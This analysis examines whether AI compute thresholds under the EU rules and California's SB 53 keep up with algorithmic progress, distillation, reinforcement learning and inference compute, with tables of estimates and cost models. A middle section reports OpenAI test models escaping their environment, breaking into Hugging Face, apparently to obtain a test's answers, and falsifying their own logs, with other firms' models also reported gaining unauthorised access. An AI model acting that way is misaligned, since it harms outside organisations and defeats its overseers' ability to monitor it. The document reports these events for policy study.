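Most newer estimates put the yearly gain at between 2 and 5 times, though a few are much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. The first is the eight-month halving from Ho and colleagues, and the second is a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third, about 3 times a year, comes from another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who divided the fall in prices of open models by the fall in hardware prices. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

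*What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on useful tasks, such as writing software without help, falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Its estimate for loss alone is somewhat below 3, because developers had shifted their attention from loss to reinforcement learning and to data that improves practical skills.

The highest estimates measure how fast the compute needed to match a leading model's capability falls once that model exists. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a central estimate of a 60-fold fall each year. One contributor to the discussion of that estimate calculated falls of 16 to 26 times a year for some capability levels, and still thought the method exaggerated progress. Later developers know the result is possible, and they can learn from the outputs of the model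 they are trying to match.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that large savings don't depend on such copying. It describes a more than tenfold gain on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, without distillation or synthetic data. It also attributes a gain of about twofold to a single new optimiser, Muon.

There are also rumours of gains of 10 times a year inside AI companies. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how companies calculate such figures and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3 times.

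The calculation that holds compute at the 2025 level is more relevant to a fixed threshold. Davidson supposes that the 2026 methods, used with 10^25 operations, match what the 2025 methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10^25, which is a gain of a factor of 2.5. Davidson expects the real difference between the two calculations to be similarly small, because a company that measures its progress every few months compares models of nearly the same scale. No company has published the data needed to check this.

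| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Patel and Han | Benchmarks at 10^19 operations, 2019–2025 | about 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, second paper | Prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | about 3 |
| Amodei | Personal estimate, 2025 | about 4 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | Useful tasks, including reinforcement learning | about 4.5 |
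| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Matching a capability that already exists | 60; 16 to 26 in the discussion |

### A faster fall in loss is not an algorithmic rate

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models, which companies normally keep secret, and proposed that developers adopt it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 (2022) onward, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

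More compute lowers the loss even when methods stay the same, so the compute needed for a given capability is not necessarily falling seven times as fast now. If k in the simple curve above is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%. A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten, used with the original amount of compute, reduces it by the same amount. Separating the two effects requires each model's training compute and a scaling curve for the older methods, which a list of losses does not include.

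The power law also makes the factor of seven hard to interpret. As loss falls, each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. So if OpenAI's models followed the standard curve, their effective compute would have accelerated by more than the slope suggests. We still wouldn't know how much of that acceleration came from better methods.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the timing. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use computing power that it had not been able to exploit. The jump would then be a delayed release of earlier progress, and the new slope would not last.

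OpenAI's method of measurement may also partly explain its figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test sample was small.

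Broader measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can become much better at predicting text without improving as much at working through a long problem.

### From yearly rates to years

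For a constant yearly gain, the time until a capability falls below a threshold is:

years = log(compute needed now / threshold) / log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | From 2 × 10^25 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4.5 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

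If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 will take 10^25 by early 2029. At a factor of 10 a year, it will take 10^25 by the end of 2027. The interval from Ho and colleagues implies that this tenfold drop takes 1.2 to 4 years. A capability that now takes twice the EU's threshold would drop below it in under eight months at a factor of 3 a year.

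These times hold for a dangerous skill only if the compute it needs falls at the same rate as the compute needed to predict text or do well on general benchmarks. Nobody has measured the rate for hacking or for help with biological weapons. For a skill that developers deliberately train, such as finding faults in software, the compute needed could easily fall faster than average.

### Distillation

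The rates based on loss describe pre-training. Three other developments can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. Of these, distillation depends most directly on someone else's training run.

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from text that people wrote, much of it repetitive or wrong. In distillation, it learns from the output of a stronger "parent" model. The parent can write full solutions to hard problems, and the developer can discard bad solutions. A developer with access to the parent's internal outputs can also train the new model on the probability the parent assigns to every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only the token that came next. The new model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer of them.

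Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 operations, then distils it into a smaller model with 20 billion parameters, using 8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the smaller model takes about 10^24 operations. The European Commission's guidelines don't count the larger model's 10^26 operations toward that total, although the smaller model's abilities partly depend on them.

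A distilled model usually doesn't surpass its parent, and it may imitate the parent well on familiar problems but fail on new ones. Somebody also has to train the parent first. Distilled models therefore tend to lag behind the frontier, which makes them less of a concern under the EU's relative standard of danger than under California's absolute one.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

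In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. The model can learn to break problems into steps, check its work and use tools. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not measure any of this.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how large the effect can be. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pre-training loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and Mowshowitz concludes that almost all the company's progress in those years must have come from training done after pre-training and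 from models that reason at length.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve when pre-training loss is held constant. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed with the kind of text Ivanov used to measure the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

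The EU and the American states count compute used for reinforcement learning, so the legal total understates capability only when that compute adds more capability than the same amount would have added in pre-training. This was probably true of early reasoning models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that improvements after pre-training could be worth roughly 5 to 20 times more training compute, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. As developers use more compute after pre-training, the legal total should reflect more of the resulting gain.

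It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning permanently raised the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, stayed on its earlier trend, possibly because reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of that kind.

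nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the writer has continued to update, separates the trend by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help write code. nostalgebraist suggests that it was the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, each company gets one such increase in speed, and it would be wrong to extrapolate a series of them.

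### Compute used when the model runs

Training compute is fixed once a developer finishes a model, but users can still use more compute on each answer. They can let the model reason for longer, ask it the same question many times, or connect it to software that lets it plan, use tools and remember earlier steps. None of this extra compute counts toward the thresholds in force.

Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

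1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. For a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 100 attempts take about 2 × 10^17 operations. A training run at the EU's threshold takes 50 million times as many.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. These figures illustrate how inference compute can replace training compute, and are not measurements. How much it can replace depends on the task. A program either runs or fails, so a user can easily discard bad attempts. Testing a laboratory procedure may require carrying it out, in which case a hundred plausible answers are not much more useful than one. Repeated attempts are also rarely independent,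 because a model tends to make the same mistake in interpreting a problem each time.

A regulator who tests a model at release measures what it can do with a particular budget and set of tools. The same model may do considerably more a year later, without a change to its parameters or training compute.

### Narrow biology models

In the cases so far, training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability because methods improved. The danger from some specialised models, however, never depended much on general scale.

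A biology model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It can help researchers predict how a change to a protein will affect it, or design a new one. The same capabilities might help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous. Such a model needs far less training compute than a general-purpose model because it doesn't have to write essays or hold a conversation. Training one with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of sequence data takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/170 of the EU's threshold.

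President Biden's executive order allowed for this with its separate threshold of 10^23 for biological data, though the model in this example would have been below that too. The EU has no equivalent threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that produces only protein sequences doesn't count as general-purpose, so even a much lower compute threshold wouldn't cover it.

Training compute is also a poor guide to which biology models are risky. Two models of the same size trained on the same amount of data would use the same compute, even if only one was trained on sequences from viruses that infect humans. That model could be considerably more useful to someone trying to alter such a virus.

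## Have dangerous capabilities already appeared below the line?

Showing that a compute threshold has missed a dangerous model requires knowing both how many operations the model's training took and what harm the model can do. Developers usually keep the number of operations secret. Several cases from 2026 provide one of these facts, but none provides both.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The best evidence on compute is Sam McCandlish's statement of 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in a forum thread started by backslashN. Some took considerably less, according to IT之家.

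McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors and used it to argue for a lower threshold that would bring more Claude models under the law, which makes it more believable. But the disclosure also advertises Anthropic's efficiency, since McCandlish added that the company thinks it trains models with less compute than its rivals do.

McCandlish did not name the models, give a total for any of them, or explain how Anthropic counts operations, beyond confirming that later training is included.

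Because the models aren't named, "most" could still mean that the strongest ones are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Mythos and Fable are above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 are below it. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, so even an informed outsider's estimates can be far off.

The statement gives no totals, so it applies only to the American threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 2 × 10^25 are both below California's threshold and above the EU's. Anthropic has roughly placed one older model in this range. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations.

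The counting method matters when a model is distilled from a larger one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute could be below 10^26 operations even though its abilities depended on a much larger training run. California's law does not mention the compute used to train a parent model, so a developer could probably leave it out of the total.

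Even with these gaps, the statement is strong evidence that compute has become a poor guide to general capability. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was presumably more capable than xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI had listed a year earlier at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the Claude model used less than 10^26, it needed less than a quarter of Grok-3's compute, and California would class Grok-3 as a frontier model but not the Claude model.

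The statement does not show that any of these models is dangerous. A model can advance the frontier in mathematics or programming without being much help to someone planning an attack. McCandlish also did not cite a test of hacking or biological skills for any model below the threshold.

backslashN worried that developers might soon be able to build dangerous models, or might be able to already, with amounts of compute that nobody monitors. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the methods that became available later in 2026 cut the requirement to a third. A new model as capable as Fable 5.0 would then take 10^26 operations, right at California's threshold, and one as capable as Fable 5.2 would take more. Both inputs are guesses. If they are about right, though, the threshold still catches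 the most capable models of 2026 but would miss equally capable ones trained with slightly better methods in 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence of dangerous behaviour comes from two models that OpenAI was testing internally in the summer of 2026. They escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. No human directed the attack, and the models were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

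The models were running as many agents, copies that each pursue a goal without supervision. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Pho dates the events to June and July, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, puts the escape in late July, closer to when OpenAI disclosed it.

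OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May. It let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their report is therefore better evidence of what the models did than of whether OpenAI could have stopped them.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. In August, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's critical safety threshold for cyber capabilities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI thought Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated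 attacks on its own, and paused some internal work until it had strengthened its security.

These cases are better evidence of danger than a benchmark score, because in most of them the models broke into real systems. But none of the accounts gives the models' training compute, which could have been on either side of 10^26.

### Why California's law did not apply

California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face incident under SB 53. The law limits which incidents must be reported, so the models were not necessarily below its compute threshold.

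The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report an incident that meets two conditions. The incident must involve one of the developer's frontier models, and whether a model counts as frontier depends on its training compute. It must also be one of four kinds of "critical safety incident", which are defined by what happened.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
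|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No reported harm near the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
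| Deception by a frontier model to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three rows require actual harm, so the incident would not have met any of them even if OpenAI's models had been trained with ten times the compute in California's threshold.

The deception clause is the only one that might have applied. The agents falsified logs during the test. The statute exempts evaluations only from this clause, and only if they were designed to elicit the deception. Mission Local's summary, that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation, omits these limits. OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking skills, apparently not to provoke deception, so a lawyer could argue that it had to report. It would be harder to prove that the false logs showed a materially increased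 catastrophic risk, a phrase the act does not define.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That statement alone could refer to compute or to the seriousness of the incident. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident". Neither official mentioned compute, and the spokesperson's remark suggests that the office was relying on the definition of an incident.

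Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, was more ambiguous, calling it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local understood this to mean thresholds of threat. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, two models that predate the law.

According to IT之家, McCandlish claimed instead that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This could be true. If OpenAI's models were below the threshold, the act encouraged but did not require a report, however serious the incident. But McCandlish conceded that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. The official explanation doesn't depend on OpenAI's compute, and the text of the act supports it for three of the four kinds of incident. The definition of an incident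 is therefore the better-supported reason, and compute is at most a possible second one.

The models' stage of development may also have mattered. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. SB 53 already covers some internal use, through the risk summaries that large developers send the state and the incident form, which must record whether the incident involved internal use. But the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model partway through a larger run might not count until its training compute passes that figure, even if it can already break into other companies' systems.

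Legislators chose these limits late in the process. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing two and a half weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists the changes made to answer opponents. One change limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Another removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. Before these changes, the Hugging Face incident might have been reportable even without an injury, and perhaps even if the models were below the 10^26 threshold.

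Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore not have made OpenAI report the incident. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

A separate complaint against OpenAI does depend on compute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that the company may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The act requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments only for frontier models, so the duty would not apply if Astra took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders have no figure from OpenAI with which to check this.

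### California's review of the law

On 18 November 2026, California released a review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) connects the review to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

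The governor's listed recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. These two measures address the gaps that the Hugging Face incident exposed most clearly. In the list, the governor neither proposes changing the 10^26 threshold nor attributes the unreported incidents to it.

The review recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", which could make the compute threshold matter less. Taken literally, that would include companies whose models are all below the threshold, although the governor's list does not define the term. The California Department of Technology is due to review the threshold separately in its first yearly assessment, by 1 January 2027.

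*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published eight days earlier, also concentrates on reporting. It concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions the state still has to get right in carrying out the law.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model below the threshold would be harder to deal with than a closed one. Users can remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't withdraw it after discovering a problem.

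In October 2026, Epoch AI compared the cyber skills of open and closed models in its *Data Insights*. The best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

This finding does not include GLM-5.3's training compute, but the usual formula gives an idea of what is plausible. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes:

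6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure, which excludes reinforcement learning, is below both thresholds. To reach 10^26 on the same data, a model would have to use more than 550 billion parameters per token, compared with Nesov's guess of 450 billion for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had two models just above 10^25 in Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 and none above 10^26. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably below California's threshold, but it is much harder to guess whether it is above or below the EU's.

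The lag of 6 to 7 months measures how quickly open developers catch up, not how much compute they save. To measure the savings, a regulator would ideally compare GLM-5.3 with an older model that had the same cyber score and a known, larger compute total. Epoch AI's result doesn't allow this, because the developers of the leading closed models keep their totals secret too. Some of the closed models GLM-5.3 caught up with may themselves have used less than 10^26 operations, if McCandlish's statement applies to them.

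The lag still gives a rough idea of when more worrying skills will spread. If it holds, open-weight models will match the best closed models of June 2026 around the turn of the year. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing and may have been more capable than any model on the market, so matching them could take longer.

A model can also score high on a cyber index without causing harm. Epoch AI found in October that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. That is some evidence against a general wave of AI-assisted crime, but a measure based on individuals would probably miss attacks on companies or a single very destructive attack. The index also covers only cyber skills, so GLM-5.3's score doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

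### Which cases count

| Case | Training compute | Evidence of danger | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26, according to Anthropic | None tied to a named model | Highly capable models below California's threshold |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below 10^26; probably above 10^25 | None given | A capable model below California's threshold |
| OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident | Unknown | They broke into another company | Dangerous behaviour; the missing report turns mainly on the definition of an incident |
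| OpenAI's Astra | Unknown | OpenAI's own critical cyber threshold | A dangerous capability, on an unknown side of the threshold |
| GLM-5.3 | Unknown; probably below 10^26 | Cyber score 6 to 7 months behind closed models | Substantial cyber skill, probably below California's threshold |

California's threshold has already missed models that count as dangerous under the EU's relative standard, because some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations advanced the frontier. But nobody has shown that it has missed a model that is dangerous under California's own absolute standard, since no case in the table combines evidence of catastrophic risk with a confirmed total below 10^26.

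Still, such a model probably exists or soon will. The Hugging Face incident shows that models can attack real companies without human direction, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that developers can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. Nothing suggests that hacking needs unusually large training runs.

The case against the EU's threshold is much weaker. Sonnet 3.7 was probably above 10^25, and McCandlish did not claim that any Claude model was below it. GLM-5.3 is the model in the table most likely to have serious cyber skills while falling below 10^25, and Z.ai could show whether it does fall below by publishing the model's total training compute.

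## How do the two changes interact?

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of reaching a compute threshold and the cost of building a dangerous capability by the same percentage. Better training methods lower only the cost of the capability, because the threshold counts operations no matter how well a developer uses them. The cost of the capability therefore falls faster than the cost of reaching the threshold. A simple calculation illustrates how much faster, using round numbers that are not forecasts.

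### A model with two rates

Let T be the legal threshold, and let K be the number of operations that a developer needs at the start for some dangerous capability. The price of an operation falls by a factor of h each year, and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of a. If an operation costs p dollars at the start, then after t years:

cost of reaching the threshold = p × T / h^t

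cost of the dangerous capability = p × K / (a × h)^t

Suppose T and K both start at 10^26 operations, a run of that size costs $100 million, h is 1.4 and a is 3. The rates h and a are both within the range of published estimates.

| Year | Cost of reaching the threshold | Compute needed for the capability | Cost of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | $71 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $24 million |
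| 2 | $51 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.7 million |
| 3 | $36 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.35 million |

After three years, a developer can build the dangerous capability with between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations without being covered by the law. The top of this range is 27 times the bottom, which is a^3. Hardware prices determine how many developers can afford this much compute, but they don't change the width of the range.

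To count those developers, suppose the number who can spend at least a given sum is inversely proportional to that sum, so that 10 can spend $100 million, 100 can spend $10 million and 1,000 can spend $1 million. At the start, the same 10 developers can reach both the threshold and the capability. Three years later, 27 can reach the threshold (a 2.7-fold increase) and 741 can reach the capability (a 74-fold increase). About 96% of the developers who could build the dangerous model couldn't afford to cross the threshold.

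If hardware prices then halved overnight, both groups would double, to about 55 and 1,480, and the share would still be 96%. Under this assumption about budgets, the share depends only on how far the compute needed for the capability has fallen below the threshold.

The 96% is the share of developers able to build such a model, not the share of dangerous models, that the law would miss. The 27 richer developers could also reach the capability with a small training run and stay below the threshold, and most of the 741 would probably never try.

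In the model, *a* stays constant, which is unlikely in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, starting from less than a tenth of the pre-training total. If reasoning training keeps adding more capability per operation than pre-training does, the compute needed for a dangerous capability could drop suddenly and then fall more slowly.

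A fixed threshold also implies that danger appears suddenly at one level of compute. Some skills seem to appear this way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law journal article, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying skill improves gradually. But all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many dangers, since an attack that almost works may do no damage.

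*The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI development. It cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At any of these rates, a government would have to keep lowering its threshold, and eventually developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

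A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, running for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 2.8 × 10^22 operations. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, a run of that size will be enough to produce it in about seven and a half years if a is 3, or in two years if a is 60. Hardware progress shortens the longer wait to under six years, because a server of the same price will perform more operations. For this reason, Barnett describes unmonitored hardware and algorithmic progress as making each other worse.

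### Other ways budgets could be spread

The 96% figure depends heavily on the assumption about budgets. The next table changes only the number of developers at each budget.

| How budgets are spread | Growth in developers able to cross the threshold | Growth in developers able to reach the capability | Share of capable developers who can't cross | Share if hardware prices then halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
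| A hundredth as many developers at ten times the budget | 7.5-fold | 5,500-fold | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A tenth as many at ten times the budget | 2.7-fold | 74-fold | 96% | 96% |
| About a third as many at ten times the budget | 1.7-fold | 8.6-fold | 81% | 81% |
| As many at ten times the budget, up to a maximum of $1 billion | 1.4-fold | 2.9-fold | 50% | 45% |
| Most developers within a factor of ten of $100,000, fewer further away (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) | 3.9-fold | 96-fold | 96% | 94% |
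| 10 companies with $1 billion and 1,000 with $1 million | None | None | 0% | 99% |

In the first three rows, the number of developers falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in budget, so hardware prices don't affect the share. In the fourth and fifth rows, cheaper hardware lowers the share slightly, because the number of developers who can afford to reach the threshold grows by a larger proportion than the number who can afford to reach the capability.

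The last row is the most awkward for a regulator. After three years the capability costs $1.35 million, so the 1,000 small companies can't quite afford it and the law appears to work perfectly. When hardware prices halve, all of them can build it without being able to cross the threshold. If there is a wide gap between rich and poor developers, a regulator can infer little about the next year from years of good results.

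Nobody has published a count of AI developers by budget. The nearest evidence is the distribution of models by training compute, which Kumar and Manning measured for their forecast. The models in each tenfold band of training compute used about ten times as much compute in total as those in the band below, but each model also used about ten times as much, so the bands held roughly equal numbers of models. That matches the fourth row of the table, where the share is only 50%.

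Kumar and Manning also tried several corrections for the small models missing from their database. The largest corresponds to the third row, where the share is 81%. For the share to be 96%, the same total compute would have to go into every band, with ten times as many models in each band as in the one above. Counting models also isn't the same as counting developers, since one large company can train dozens of models. A share between 50% and 96% seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

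### When can a threshold be wrong in both directions at once?

Critics often say that fixed thresholds cover too much and too little at the same time. This can't happen in the simple model, where everyone uses the same methods and there is one level of danger, so every model above a certain amount of compute is dangerous and every model below it is harmless.

If the threshold is higher than the compute needed to train a dangerous model, the law misses the dangerous models trained with amounts between the two, but every model it covers is dangerous. If the threshold is lower, the law covers some harmless models and misses no dangerous ones. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a dangerous capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP, the law would cover too much for about two years and too little from then on.

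Cheaper hardware brings more harmless models under the law only while the threshold is lower than the compute needed for the dangerous capability. Once that compute has fallen below the threshold, any company that crosses the threshold with up-to-date methods has built a dangerous model, however few employees it has. Many people count small companies brought over the threshold by cheap chips as over-inclusion, but in this case the law covers a dangerous model, even though it may be a heavy burden on the company.

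Both errors can occur together once the model's assumptions are relaxed, most importantly the assumption that all developers are equally efficient.

#### Unequal efficiency

Suppose the best developers need 3.7 × 10^24 operations to reach the dangerous capability and an inefficient one needs 40 times as many, or about 1.5 × 10^26. California's law would cover a model that the inefficient developer trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is too little for the dangerous capability. The law would not cover a model with that capability if one of the best developers trained it with 5 × 10^24.

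A factor of 40 is realistic. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to predict each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer, then converted the differences between developers into multiples of compute. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as that group.

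Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency. After accounting for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 186. Some developers may have trained specifically for mathematics. If so, the spread could be just as wide for hacking or any other skill that only some companies train for.

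These ratios probably overstate differences in skill. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from each model's parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used to train any stronger "teacher" model it learned from. They list teacher models among the possible sources of an advantage. But the EU doesn't count a teacher model's compute either, so a regulator there has the same problem.

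Differences in age have the same effect. A model trained in 2023 with 2 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold. If methods have since improved 27-fold, a new model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold but as capable as one that would have taken 2.2 × 10^26 in 2023. If models become dangerous at a capability level between these two, the threshold covers the harmless old model and misses the dangerous new one. California already has a milder version of this problem, since its threshold appears to cover Grok-3 but not some stronger, later Claude models.

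#### Several kinds of harm

A threshold can also cover both too much and too little if different kinds of models become dangerous at different amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. The gap can be wider. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

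Suppose a model that designs viruses becomes dangerous when trained with 10^23 operations, and a model that writes software becomes able to attack companies by itself at 3 × 10^26. California's threshold of 10^26 would then miss the virus model and cover a programming model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that can't attack companies by itself.

The example works only because the models are specialised. If every large model gained every skill, the programming model would also have passed the danger level for biology, and covering it would be correct. So the example requires both several harms and some large models that lack the dangerous skills smaller ones have, for example because their developers removed the biology data.

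#### Danger relative to a moving frontier

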